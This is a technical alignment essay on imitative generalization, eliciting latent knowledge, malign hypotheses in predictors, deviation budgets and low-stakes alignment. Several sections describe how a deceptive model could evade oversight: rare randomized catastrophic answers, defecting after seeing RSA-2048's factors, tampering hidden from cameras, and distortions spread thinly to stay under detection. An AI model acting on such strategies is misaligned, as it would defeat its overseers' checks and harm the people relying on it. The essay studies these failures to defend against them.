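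Barnes says that this version gives exactly the result of a Bayesian update on all of D. That is true if the data term averages the log-probabilities given by the separate hypotheses in z. But in Christiano's description, people report one probability for each example, which already reflects the uncertainty in z, so a z that includes several hypotheses can score too well. Suppose that, on 100 examples, one rule gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on the first half and 0.01 on the second, and another rule does the reverse. Either rule alone loses about 333 bits, and so does a Bayesian who is unsure which of the two is true throughout. If z describes the rules as equally likely, people report 0.5 every time, which loses only 100 bits. This flaw in the scoring rule is fixable, and the example below avoids it by comparing single rules.

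### Huskies on snow and on grass

Barnes illustrates the method with labellers who are familiar with dogs but don't know the names of the breeds. They have no guide to identifying breeds, only a set of labelled photos, D. All the huskies in D happen to be on snow, while some in D\* are on grass.

One possible text says that a photo shows a husky if the bottom half is mostly white. Another says that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. In Barnes's version both fit D equally well, so ordinary training might find either, and a network that learned the first would fail on photos taken on grass. People find the second far more plausible, even if they have never knowingly seen a husky, because they expect a breed name to describe the dog rather than the ground.

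The human prior can also outweigh a small difference in fit. Suppose D has 100 photos. People give each correct label a probability of 0.99 with the snow rule and 0.95 with the body-shape rule, perhaps because some dogs are facing away from the camera. The snow rule gains $\log_2(0.99/0.95)$, or about 0.06 bits, per photo, for a total of about 6 bits. The search will still choose body shape if people consider the snow rule more than 64 times less plausible than the body-shape rule, which doesn't require much confidence.

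With 1,000 photos, however, the snow rule gains about 60 bits. To offset that, people would have to consider it roughly $10^{18}$ times less plausible, and hardly anyone is that certain about photographs. With enough data, a bad explanation that fits only slightly better can therefore outweigh a good prior.

One photo of a husky on grass would change this a good deal. If the snow rule gives that photo's label a probability of 0.01 and the body-shape rule gives it 0.95, the snow rule loses about 6.6 bits relative to the body-shape rule, which is more than it gained from the first 100 photos. The search could also find a better text than either of these, such as one saying that huskies are large, fluffy and wolf-like, and that the ones in this collection were mostly standing on snow. This text should fit D about as well as the snow rule, and people would find it much easier to believe. A labeller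 who had read it would still recognise a husky on grass.

Much depends on how good the search is. Barnes points out that long strings of text are hard to search over because they can't be adjusted in small steps the way a network's parameters can. She and Christiano suggest that people could propose descriptions or changes to the current one, and a model could learn to generate similar proposals. The search would then run over the model's compact internal codes instead of raw text. Christiano thinks it quite plausible that this would be no harder than training an ordinary network, but he lists the difficulty of the search as one of the two main problems with the approach.

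The other is that people who have read a few pages about D may predict worse than a network trained on all of it. People probably learn more from photos of huskies than from a description, and Barnes suggests adding diagrams. She is less sure how anyone could help people follow instructions about protein folding. Christiano would let z be as large as a library and use amplification or debate to help people use it. Two AI systems might argue about what to predict for x, assuming everything in the library is true. Each would cite a few passages, and the person would judge the argument without reading the rest.

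In 2020 Christiano imagined z as much larger than the network it had to compete with, but he later told a commenter that he had moved away from this view. A network's parameters are already a compressed record of what it learned from D, so he expected z to be about the same size and to look more like the network's own structure. He had come to think this was really hard, and "maybe in some sense just a reframing of the original problem".

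### Why this might keep out a malign reasoner

In the SmartVault, D would contain past plans and the footage that followed, and z would explain how the vault and its machinery work. People who knew all this could work out that a plan puts a screen in front of the lens, even though the forecast video shows an undisturbed diamond. A reporter that learned to imitate them would also answer correctly. The ordinary human simulator answers as people would without this knowledge, whereas Barnes wants the answers people would give if they had learned from all the data themselves.

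The method might also exclude malign hypotheses, because it changes what training rewards. Training an ordinary predictor favours anything in the network that lowers the loss on D, including a reasoner with its own aims. In Christiano's scheme, the loss for the network that imitates people instead measures how well it predicts what a person would say about x after taking z as given. A commenter, Charlie Steiner, worried that this network might store extra facts about D because it has so many parameters. Christiano replied that this wouldn't help the network, since facts about the data improve its score only if they are in z, where they can change the person's predictions.

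Anything learned from D therefore has to go through a text that people evaluate. A malign hypothesis could also be written as such a text, with a description of a distant civilisation and an instruction to predict whatever its inhabitants would output. However short that text was, people would presumably find it much less plausible than an account of cameras and thieves, and they can use what they already know about their own world to judge it.

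In imitative generalization, people make their predictions with z, so a pleasant text that left out the real reasons would get a good plausibility score but lead them to predict D badly. Suppose developers instead trained an oracle to forecast the future and explain itself, and penalised explanations that sounded suspicious. The oracle could forecast by one method and describe another, since nothing would tie the explanation to the forecast.

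Christiano compares the assisted human to the programming language that the universal prior uses, and z to the program it selects. With a better language, a sensible account of the world takes fewer bits, so a reasoner inside the system has less room to improve on that account. This hope depends on people's judgment, and people are often bad at assigning priors even to simple statements. It isn't obvious who would do better, though, and if people concluded that a network's prior was better than their own, they could use it instead. The protection also fails if z misleads the people who judge it or is too complicated for them to read.

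### Whether the strange prior comes back

The scheme still uses neural networks, including one that imitates the people who have read z\*. In the discussion under *Learning the prior*, the commenter ESRogs asked whether this leaves "the same problem at one remove". The imitating network has the same strange prior as any other neural network, so it might learn a strange imitation of a person.

Christiano replied that people can keep drawing questions at random from D\* and answering them, so that the network trains on the same kind of questions it will later answer. The two sets of questions are then independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), and he thinks networks work well under that condition. A network trained on D is shown huskies only on snow and must extrapolate to grass. The imitating network trains on labels that people gave to both, so a reliance on snow would show up as training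 errors. The people who use z\* make the step from D to D\*.

Another commenter asked whether the AI assistants that help people use a large z would bring the original problem back, since they are trained models too. Christiano said developers should train separate assistants for D and D\*, or train one on both, rather than train one on D and then run it on D\*.

Christiano first stated the argument a little too strongly, writing that the generalization now comes "entirely from human beliefs". One reader observed that two networks with different designs would almost certainly learn slightly different imitations from the same labels, and that the differences can't come from the people who gave the labels. Christiano explained that he had meant only the generalization from one kind of question to another. He also agreed that an image classifier trained this way would still be vulnerable to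 adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them.

Daniel Kokotajlo raised a case that matters more for a malign predictor. Suppose people answer N questions to train the model, and it then answers 10N more from the same pool. The model can't tell which questions belong to training, but it could give a catastrophic answer to each question with probability 1/(10N). If N is 1,000, that probability is 1 in 10,000, so the model has about a 90% chance of answering all 1,000 training questions without a catastrophic answer, and then about a 63% chance of giving at least one in the next 10,000.

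Christiano conceded that matched questions give "a bound on average quality", and that people need another method for failures too rare to appear in training. But he thought that without z people "weren't even in the game", because they wouldn't know enough to tell a good answer from a bad one. A method that found the rare failures would be useless if nobody could recognise them.

### What random checks guarantee

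Evan Hubinger agreed with Kokotajlo and developed the point in a separate 2020 response. He didn't think "i.i.d." correctly described what Christiano's scheme offers. Given some training data and a new example, no test can establish that they came from the same distribution, because one can always construct a distribution that fits the training data and gives the new example any probability. A network that does well on new examples does so partly because its own prior favours the right distribution. If that prior is malign, matching the training data to the new examples won't remove the problem by itself.

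Training and deployment also differ in ways that a capable model could detect. Hubinger recalls Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. A model could behave well until it saw the factors and badly afterwards. The developers can't show it the factors during training because they don't have them.

Hubinger valued the scheme because people can check its answers. For any question in D\*, someone with access to z\* can work out their own answer and compare. By checking a random sample of the model's answers, including those it gives in real use, they can estimate how it behaves on average. This is harder with amplification alone, because the correct answer is either what an impossibly large group of people would conclude together or something that depends on the model being checked.

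Another researcher asked how this differed from the ordinary practice of testing a model on examples held back from training. They ended up largely agreeing that safety depends on whether the checked answers are representative of the answers people will rely on. The training questions can come from a different source, and matching them too mainly helps the model do well on the checks.

Hubinger also thought a person might not always need to produce the answer independently. The model could give a justification, and the person could decide whether it showed that they would have reached the same answer. This would make checking less work when z\* is very large. The other researcher objected that this approach assumes people are convinced only of things that are true. Hubinger shared the concern but pointed out that debate relies on much the same assumption.

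The checks fail if the model can predict which answers people will examine. Even if it can't, how much the checks show depends on how many there are. After 1,000 random checks without an error, one can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.3%, but the model in Kokotajlo's example fails thirty times less often than that. Random checks should expose a human simulator, provided z\* contains what people need to know, because the simulator is wrong in most of the cases where the footage fools an uninformed observer. They give much less protection against a malign model that has learned to imitate people almost perfectly and needs only one false answer.

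## Checking the explanation that the search finds

Random checks compare a model's answers with what people would say after studying z\*, the explanation with the best score. If z\* misleads those people, the model can match them every time and still be wrong. The method therefore depends on people being able to reject a bad explanation, even one that a powerful search has selected for its high score.

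### False explanations that people believe

The score rewards z for being plausible and for helping people predict D, but D only tests predictions of what the sensors record. In the SmartVault, one text might say that repeatedly accessing a memory location freezes the camera's picture, and another might say that it locks the diamond to its pedestal. If people forecast the same footage with either text, both fit D equally well, although only the first reveals the tampering. The score then favors whichever text people find more plausible.

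A search through many texts also tends to find texts that people overrate. Suppose a million texts are equally good, and people's plausibility judgments contain random errors with a standard deviation of 5 bits. People will overrate their top-rated text by about 24 bits, or a factor of roughly 16 million. In Barnes's husky example, that advantage would easily outweigh the evidence from 100 photos. Real errors are probably worse than random ones, because people share biases that a search can exploit.

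In Christiano's scheme, people judge new texts as the search reaches them. This corrects the network that imitates their judgments, but not the judgments themselves. Charlie Steiner worried that a large z might contain patterns that teach the imitating network something while looking like nonsense to a reader. Christiano replied that z's only use is to help a human predict, so nonsense would not help. That is true as long as the network imitates people accurately on strange texts. A strong search will tend to find texts where the imitation fails, so people would have to keep labelling those.

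### Judging a text that nobody can read

An explanation that competes with a large network may be far too long to read. Using it to make one prediction is easier than judging whether it is plausible, because two debating AI systems can quote the few passages relevant to a prediction, while a judgment of plausibility has to cover the whole text.

Christiano suggested storing z as a tree, with a short summary at the top and more detail at each level below. If every entry expands into ten others, a reader can get from the summary to any word of a trillion-word text in twelve steps. A model would produce entries on request, and a person would judge only whether an entry agreed with the ones directly beneath it. A debater who thought z was false could lead that person down to the faulty entry.

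This might also expose a passage that a person or some other reasoner had planted for later use. Suppose an entry doesn't affect any prediction about D but changes the answer about one future plan. Christiano argued that the model that evaluates plausibility would have a reason to find this entry, because it makes z more complicated without improving the fit. This protection depends on that model's ability to find one entry among a trillion words.

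In 2022, Geoffrey Irving, one of the originators of debate, worked with Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger on a further difficulty. On the simplest reading, the plausibility of z is the probability that all its statements are true. If z contains 1,000 independent statements and each is 99% likely, that probability is about 0.004%. If all 1,000 restate the same claim, it is 99%. The probability for a real text would fall between these, depending on how its statements are related.

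Irving's example suggests that if people tried to sort the statements into independent groups and judge one group at a time, the groups would have no clear edges. A language model can turn a sentence about huskies into one about ripe tomatoes through a long series of small changes. Each sentence is closely related to its neighbours, but the first and last are unrelated.

He also considered whether people could work out the total from judgments about a few statements at a time. In general they can't, as a fair four-sided die shows. Let A be the statement that the roll is 1 or 2, and B that it is 1 or 3. Now compare two possible third statements:

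| Third statement | Probability of each statement | Probability of each pair | Probability of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| The roll is 2 or 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| The roll is 1 or 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A judge who looked only at single statements and pairs couldn't tell a possible story from an impossible one. Here an honest debater can point to all three statements together. But similar examples exist with twenty statements, where any nineteen are consistent but the full set is not. For debate to work, either z must not contain such sets or there must always be a short way to point them out, and nobody has shown that either holds.

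When a commenter on Barnes's post raised a version of this problem, the reply was that people don't have to estimate the total, only say whether a change makes z more or less plausible, and that they can have AI help. That makes many judgments easier, but replacing "2 or 3" with "1 or 4" is also a single change, and someone checking pairs would see no difference. Christiano later set aside the problem of length and considered people with plenty of time to study a z the size of a network. He expected the extension to people with limited time to be straightforward, which seems optimistic given Irving's examples.

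### Explanations that contain a program

Some knowledge is hard to put into words. Barnes imagines a blind person who has to label photos of dogs from written instructions. The text would have to explain how to find edges and shapes by calculating with individual pixels. She suggests z could instead be a neural network with notes about what its parts do, so the person could consult the detectors for ears, tails and fur without knowing how they work.

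The notes could be false. A network with its snow detector labelled "husky" would do just as well on D, where every husky stands on snow. Barnes hopes people would notice that this detector takes no input from the ear and fur detectors, and judge the label implausible. This works if the connections are simple enough to follow.

At the extreme, z could consist of a program and an instruction to run it. People could follow the instruction and forecast accurately without learning anything, and the program might contain the same malign reasoner they had hoped to exclude. They would presumably find an unexplained program implausible, but a slightly better fit to a large enough dataset would outweigh that, as with the snow rule. The builder could ban opaque programs, but would lose any accuracy that only those programs provide.

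Irving thought that z would probably end up being the weights of a neural network. One critic, who worked through the scheme in detail in 2022, asked whether it would then reduce to "microscope AI", a proposal in which developers train a network, study what it has learned, and let people use the lessons without ever relying on the network's own decisions. Barnes had already compared the two, saying that imitative generalization searches directly for something people can understand, whereas microscope AI extracts it from a trained network afterwards. Both need an understandable version of the network's knowledge to exist. The critic was unsure whether to keep working on the scheme's details or to work on interpretability instead, and doubted that the scheme dealt with models that behave well only until nobody can modify them.

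In reply, Irving agreed that the basic problem is hard to avoid. Some of what a model knows is statistical, and he didn't see how a tool could convey this to people without simplifying it. That leaves two ways to be safe. Either the simplified account is accurate enough that the remaining errors fall within a safety margin, or something like ELK works and developers restrict the model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret.

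### An explanation with no diamond in it

Christiano and colleagues assume that all these technical problems can be solved and still find a counterexample to imitative generalization. In their version, z is a change to the human Bayes net. The builder proposes this approach after the one using AI assistants fails, hoping that people will now benefit from a search as efficient as gradient descent.

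Ideally, the search would add to what people know without changing the rest of their model of the world. It might give them a better model of transistors while keeping their variables for diamonds and robbers. They could then recognise and correctly label an attack on the camera's electronics that no human would have understood before. A reporter that reasoned with the old human net would label such attacks incorrectly, so training would no longer favour it.

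The breaker answers that the best net may contain no variable for a diamond or a robber. If a plan covers the lens with a picture of the undisturbed room, people using such a net correctly forecast footage of a safe diamond, since the search trained them to predict footage. But nothing in the net represents whether the diamond is still in the room. If they judge by the footage, they answer that it is, and the reporter learns to say what a human would believe. If they leave the answer blank, the training data contain no labels for the cases that matter most.

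The net could also keep a variable called "diamond" but change what it means, perhaps to whatever makes a diamond appear on camera. Christiano and colleagues consider this just as bad, or worse if nobody notices. The forecasts would stay accurate, but people would confidently give false labels.

It is hard to say how likely such a mismatch is. In the textbook example, people think in terms of solid objects while the AI represents the world as atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this example useful but unlikely, and they suspect it would be one of the easier cases to translate. An AI might instead predict society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes. They worry most about messy mismatches that people would struggle to describe. As evidence that these could occur, they point to large language models, in which researchers could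 recognise some structures but couldn't recognise many others. They allow that the unrecognised structures might use familiar concepts too.

People may still be able to overcome the mismatch, because they can inspect the new net and watch it produce its forecasts. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us the code of the simulation we live in, along with the program that turns it into video. Discovering the rules might have taken humanity tens of thousands of years, but finding ourselves in the running code might take only a few. The right correspondence might "click into place" once someone found it.

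The breaker isn't satisfied with this hope, because the builder has to say how people would recognise the right correspondence for any net they might receive. If people search for a function that turns the net's variables into sensible answers, they may find one that reads only the footage and infers the answers from it as a person would. They are then back to the original problem of training a reporter for an opaque predictor.

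### What the search would cost

To be competitive, the search must find an explanation about as useful as what ordinary training would have learned, using a similar amount of computation. For each example, ordinary training runs one network, whereas imitative generalization estimates what an assisted person would predict with the current z. If the model making this estimate is as large as the ordinary network and has to answer 100 smaller questions to imitate the assistants' help, each step takes about 100 times as much computation.

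Christiano hoped to avoid most of this by searching over compact codes that represent z. One model would expand a code into readable statements when someone needed them, and another would learn to predict an assisted person's answers directly from the code. The two could share parameters to save computation. He acknowledged that training them was an open research problem. Christiano and colleagues call imitative generalization "even more speculative" than debate and amplification.

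Heavy resource demands would affect safety as well as speed. A commenter on Barnes's post asked whether the method makes a system safer or only more capable, and the reply was that the two are hard to separate. If imitative generalization takes too many resources, and debaters can't go back through a huge dataset for every question, developers must either give up the answers that depend on the dataset or use them and hope they are true.

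Experiments could show how large the overhead is, but a brief search found no implementation or small-scale test of imitative generalization up to 2026. The closest work it found was *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), which gives a method for training a prior over natural-language hypotheses so that the resulting judgments match people's. The method sums over possible sentences instead of asking people to write any. This is a practical way to make a machine's prior more like a human one, but Christiano's scheme also needs people to evaluate the explanation and use it on new questions, and the hard cases are explanations that they can't read.

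### Whether ELK and imitative generalization can support each other

ARC's plan uses imitative generalization and ELK to address each other's weaknesses. Imitative generalization may find an opaque explanation, and people then need ELK to get answers from it. Christiano and colleagues think this step contains much of the difficulty of their plan for turning what an AI knows into a safe training objective. ELK may also fail on a predictor that plans. Their best hope in that case is to use imitative generalization to extract the inner model and give it to people without the planner.

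This could work as a recursion, despite looking circular, if each step left a simpler problem. Suppose a predictor contains a planner, and the planner's world model contains a second planner with its own world model. Imitative generalization removes the outer planner and then the inner one. People then apply ELK to the remaining model, which only makes inferences. A finite predictor can contain only a limited number of planners, so the process should end, unless making each model usable adds as much complexity as removing its planner takes away.

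Even a recursion that ends could require too much work, because one model may contain several others that need separate treatment. Suppose the work is proportional to a model's size and each model contains two smaller ones. If each smaller model is 40% as large as the one containing it, the work shrinks by a fifth at every level, and the total is at most five times the work at the first level. At 60%, the work grows by a fifth at every level, so the tenth level below the first requires about six times as much work as the first.

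The recursion also needs a worst-case solution to the base case, which nobody has. The proposal to separate a bad reporter's translation from its shortcuts would use imitative generalization, which would be circular if people needed ELK to understand the translation. It would not be circular if people could read the translation without ELK, for example as a short list of the variables that represent the diamond. But in the hardest cases for ELK, the translation is more complicated than the predictor, so a short list is least likely in those cases.

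## Counting how many errors a manipulative hypothesis can afford

Imitative generalization is meant to keep malign hypotheses out of the predictor. If one gets in anyway, Bayesian updating limits how much it can manipulate people. Whenever it gives a misleading forecast of something that people later observe, it loses weight relative to hypotheses that forecast honestly. The larger its initial lead in weight, the more the reasoner inside it can mislead people before the honest hypotheses overtake it.

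### The deviation budget

Let P be a benign hypothesis and Q a malign one, with prior weights $w_P$ and $w_Q$. Write $P(x_t)$ and $Q(x_t)$ for the probabilities they give to observation $x_t$, in light of everything before it. After $n$ observations, the posterior odds of Q against P are

$$\frac{w_Q}{w_P}\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{Q(x_t)}{P(x_t)}$$

Taking logarithms to base 2 gives Q's remaining lead in bits:

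$$\log_2\frac{w_Q}{w_P}-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log_2\frac{P(x_t)}{Q(x_t)}$$

The first term is Q's deviation budget, which is how much more total prediction loss than P it can incur before it loses its weight advantage. If Q starts 20 bits ahead, like the reasoner in the earlier example, it has about a million times the weight of P. Their weights become equal once Q's total loss exceeds P's by 20 bits.

Suppose P is almost certain that the camera will show an empty pedestal. To get people to approve the plan, Q gives that outcome a probability of only $2^{-10}$, or about one in a thousand. When the empty pedestal appears, Q loses 10 bits, and a second error of the same size uses up its lead.

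Q loses much less from smaller distortions. Suppose the next observation is the toss of a fair coin, and Q claims a 75% chance of heads. Q gains about 0.58 bits if the coin lands heads and loses 1 bit if it lands tails, for an average loss of about 0.21 bits. Q can therefore do this about 96 times before its expected loss reaches 20 bits, though the actual loss after 96 tosses will typically be within about 8 bits of 20.

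For small shifts, the number of bits lost is roughly proportional to the square of the shift, so a shift half as large loses a quarter as many bits. A reasoner can therefore have a larger total effect by spreading small shifts over many forecasts. If it can lose 20 bits, it can move 96 forecasts by 25 percentage points each, which adds 24 to the number of heads that people expect. Or it can move about 69,000 forecasts by one point each, which adds about 690.

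The size of Q's lead is hard to estimate. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* proposes a way to limit what malign hypotheses can do to a system that learns by imitation. In the discussion under it, two participants compared the lengths of the intended model and a treacherous one, but neither had a way to measure the difference. One considered models a trillion bits long and wouldn't be surprised if the intended model took 100 bits more to specify than an effective treacherous one, a difference of one part in ten billion. The other guessed that the treacherous model would be longer, but this met the same objection about program length as the earlier argument that a deceptive circuit would be wasteful.

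| Distortion | Average cost in bits | Number affordable with 20 bits | Number affordable with 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability $2^{-10}$ for an outcome that is nearly certain | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Fair coin moved to 75% | 0.21 | 96 | 480 |
| Fair coin moved to 55% | 0.007 | 2,800 | 14,000 |
| Fair coin moved to 51% | 0.0003 | 69,000 | 350,000 |

These figures assume that Q can't gain more bits along the way. This is safe if P gives the true probabilities, because no other hypothesis then predicts better on average. Q could still gain bits by luck, but the chance that it ever adds 10 bits to its initial lead is less than one in a thousand.

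If P is merely the best benign hypothesis available, Q may predict better than P most of the time. An advantage of only 0.01 bits per forecast would gain Q 10 bits every 1,000 forecasts, enough to offset one large error per thousand indefinitely. Q's total number of errors is therefore limited only if some benign hypothesis predicts about as well as Q. This is another reason to want a prior that no internal reasoner can improve on.

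### A bound on the whole predictor

A predictor may include many malign hypotheses. If each could use up 20 bits on a different occasion, people would face far more than two large errors. But a standard result in prediction theory limits what the hypotheses can do together.

A Bayesian predictor forecasts with a mixture, the average of its hypotheses weighted by how much it believes each one. If $\xi(x)$ is the probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence $x$, then

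$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(x)\;\geq\; w_P\,P(x)$$

because leaving out the other terms can only make the sum smaller. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls this property dominance and notes that the proofs of convergence depend on it. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

$$\log_2\frac{P(x)}{\xi(x)}\leq\log_2\frac{1}{w_P}$$

The left side is the mixture's total loss minus P's, in bits. If P is the true hypothesis, the mixture's total expected excess loss is therefore at most $\log_2(1/w_P)$, however long the data go on. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag credit this result to Ray Solomonoff in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013).

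*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* weights each hypothesis P so that $\log_2(1/w_P)$ is the length of P's shortest description. The direct explanation in the earlier example took 120 bits, so a mixture that includes it can lose at most 120 bits more than the true hypothesis, however many malign hypotheses it also includes. That limit allows twelve errors of 10 bits each. If the true hypothesis predicts every outcome with certainty, the mixture can favor a wrong outcome at most 120 times, because each such mistake adds at least one bit of loss.

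The same 120 bits give a weaker guarantee about how close the forecasts are to the true probabilities, because the data can be misleading. Lattimore and colleagues add up the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two at each step. The expected total is again at most 120 bits, but the bound that holds with 99% probability is much larger, about 2,200 bits. To show that their theorem is close to the best possible, they use a predictor that considers only two hypotheses, a fair coin and a source that always prints 1. If a fair coin happens to produce a long run of 1s, the predictor puts most of its weight on the wrong hypothesis, and its forecasts become very inaccurate without any deception.

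Prediction loss also differs from the loss people suffer when they act on a forecast. *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* compares a decision-maker who uses the mixture with one who knows the true probabilities. For a broad class of losses, the mixture user's total expected loss exceeds the informed decision-maker's by an amount that grows no faster than the square root of the latter's total. The extra harm can therefore keep growing, but as a shrinking fraction of the loss that remains even with the true probabilities. Similarly, in the coin example, spreading a fixed budget evenly over four times as many forecasts only doubles Q's total influence.

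### When no single decision matters much

The budget limits how many errors Q makes but not when it makes them, as the critic of bounded induction pointed out. With two errors, people might lose two cheap rings or their only diamond. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano sets aside large losses like the diamond and asks what would be enough to solve the problem when each error does little harm.

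He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. AI systems must not be able to corrupt the training process quickly or seize resources from people. If they try, retraining has to change their behaviour before they do anything irreversible.

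His more formal version covers $T$ decisions in a row. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the AI chooses $y$ at step $t$ and then behaves as an aligned AI would at every later step. Let $\rho$ be the most that any one choice can change this utility, and let $k$ be the delay before developers can train on the data from a decision. The goal is a total utility within $O(\rho k\sqrt{T})$ of what an aligned model would achieve, meaning that the shortfall is at most a constant multiple of $\rho k\sqrt{T}$.

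If the constant is one, each decision can cost at most \$1, and the delay is 10 decisions, then the permitted shortfall after 100 decisions is \$100. That is everything the system could have lost, so the guarantee is worthless. After a million decisions, the permitted shortfall is \$10,000, or one cent per decision. The guarantee becomes useful once $\rho k$, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with the total value at stake.

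Christiano argues that continued training with good feedback should achieve this goal. Because $U_t$ assumes that the AI will be aligned from the next step on, the total shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls from individual decisions. For example, if aligned behaviour throughout would be worth \$100 and the first three decisions lose \$2, nothing and \$5, the result is \$93 if every later decision is aligned. A learner that reduces its average shortfall per decision therefore reduces the total.

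An online learner makes a decision, receives feedback and adjusts before the next one. When its inputs change, it may behave badly for a while, but developers train it on the new cases until it adapts. If every decision is low-stakes, its mistakes during that period do little harm in total. Developers then don't have to anticipate every difficult case, and an occasional betrayal does no more harm than an honest mistake.

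Christiano told Filan that he likes this way of dividing the problem because the assumption is about the world in which people use the algorithm. If a researcher instead assumed that the model would adopt whatever objective it was trained on, they could move most of the difficulty into that assumption. Christiano works on the low-stakes part first because he knows how to define it and is less sure how to state the problem of preventing catastrophes.

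### When continued training is enough

The argument works only if people observe the outcomes, receive the feedback before much harm accumulates, and use a learner that behaves enough like a Bayesian. A malign predictor could exploit a failure of any of these conditions.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 small vaults, each containing a cheap ring. An AI chooses the security plan for each vault in the morning, and inspectors open every vault in the evening. If Q, with its 20-bit lead, misleads people about one vault a day, it loses its lead on the second evening. But if it misleads them about all 10,000 vaults on the first morning, it loses about 100,000 bits only after all the rings are gone. In Christiano's terms, $k$ is 10,000 here, so even a tiny $\rho$ doesn't make the situation low-stakes. The company could fix this by inspecting each vault before the AI plans for the next one, though that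 would slow everything down.

The mixture bound also assumes that the predictor keeps all its hypotheses and weighs them together. Suppose it has a million equally weighted hypotheses, one of them true, and each of the others makes a mistake on a different day. A full Bayesian predictor is barely affected, since nearly all the hypotheses give the right answer on any given day, and its total excess loss is at most 20 bits. A predictor that relies only on its single most probable hypothesis, and breaks ties badly, could use each false hypothesis on the day it errs and so be wrong 999,999 times. The same contrast came up in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, although one participant thought that so many hypotheses taking turns to fail was "pretty preposterous" in the real world.

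Gradient descent produces one network rather than a weighted collection, so it looks more like the second predictor. Theorists can prove a bound proportional to $\sqrt{T}$ for gradient descent when the loss is convex, meaning that its surface is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys to get stuck in. Neural network losses aren't convex, but Christiano still expects a similar bound to hold relative to the best model that gradient descent can find. If gradient descent misses the optimum, it should handicap aligned and unaligned models alike. A satisfactory alignment method would also have to show that the aligned model isn't much harder to find than the unaligned one, which is most of what the argument needs. Christiano considered the experiments he knew of in 2021 consistent with this and said he would revise his view if new evidence contradicted it.

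This seems reasonable for a network that makes ordinary mistakes, because training on a mistake usually makes it less likely to happen again. It is less convincing for a malign predictor, which might respond to correction by becoming more careful about when it misleads people. A comment quoted from *formal inner alignment prospectus* also raises the possibility that, even with a good objective, prior and data, an imperfect search could produce malign subagents that manipulate the search itself. The deviation budget doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that an error always lowers the weight of the hypothesis that made it.

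### What counts as good feedback

If these conditions hold, the remaining task is to find feedback that rewards the right thing. This task can be hard even when the stakes are low, and neglecting it is still dangerous. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. Such a world can still deteriorate if people don't understand what their AI systems are doing, because each step can be too small or too obscure for anyone to object to.

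Nobody can compute $U_t$ exactly, since the best decision may depend on facts that people won't learn for years. Waiting for those facts improves the feedback but delays it. Christiano gave Filan the example of an AI that writes emails on someone's behalf. The person could judge an email before it goes out, after their friend replies, or after three years, when they can see what became of the friendship. The later they judge it, the better they understand its effects. But in three years the AI will have written many more emails and had more opportunities to manipulate whatever the person uses to judge it.

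A later reader of *Low-stakes alignment* thought that existing techniques were good enough to "declare victory" on the low-stakes problem, though without a formal proof. That is plausible for tasks where people can recognise a good result, but the reader gave no argument for cases where people misjudge results, which are the cases ELK is about. Christiano expected that a good objective would probably require something like "knowing what the model knows."

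### Errors about things nobody observes

Only the probabilities Q gives to observations count against its deviation budget. Suppose a screen over the lens hides a theft. Under P the diamond will be gone, and under Q it will be safe. Both predict the same footage of a diamond on its pedestal, so every factor $Q(x_t)/P(x_t)$ equals 1 and its logarithm is 0. After a million frames, Q still has the lead it began with. The mixture bound still holds, but it only guarantees good forecasts of the footage.

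Occasional inspections would penalize such errors. If someone checks the room after one theft in a hundred, and Q gives an empty pedestal a probability of $2^{-10}$ each time, Q loses an average of 0.1 bits per theft. A 20-bit lead would last about 200 thefts. As with other random checks, this fails if Q can predict which rooms people will inspect.

A false prediction of disaster also doesn't count as an error if nobody then carries out the plan, because the prediction is never tested. Christiano's formal definition avoids this by assuming that the AI sometimes acts at random, which gives every available choice some chance of being tested. Random actions are easier to accept with cheap rings than with a vault that holds one valuable diamond.

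By the same arithmetic, a few mistaken labels can favour the human simulator. Suppose the direct translator starts 20 bits ahead, and in one training case the labeller is misled by what the screen shows and gives the wrong answer. The direct translator gave that answer a probability of $2^{-10}$, so it loses 10 bits, while the human simulator loses almost nothing. A second such label removes the direct translator's lead, and each later one puts it about 10 bits further behind.

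## Protecting decisions where one error is too many

Suppose a malign hypothesis Q starts 20 bits ahead of a benign hypothesis P. For a million forecasts, Q gives the same probabilities as P, so it keeps its whole lead. Then the SmartVault's owner considers a plan that would let a thief take the diamond. Q gives the theft a probability of only $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, so the owner approves the plan. Q loses its lead only after the thief has taken the diamond.

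Averaged over all the forecasts, Q lost only 0.00002 bits more per forecast than P. One serious error about the diamond could produce the same average as thousands of tiny errors about cheap rings, so a bound on average loss doesn't distinguish between them. More forecasts would make the average smaller without making the decision about the diamond any safer. In a high-stakes setting, people need protection that applies to the individual decision.

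### Asking a person when hypotheses disagree

When the owner considers the plan, P and Q disagree about it for the first time. A system that tracks both hypotheses could treat the disagreement as a warning and let a person decide.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, turn this idea into a precise rule. Their system, the imitator, learns to choose actions as a particular person would. It has many hypotheses about this person, the demonstrator, and updates their weights whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it does three things:

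1. It ranks the hypotheses by weight. It keeps each one that has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives to the demonstrator choosing that action.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

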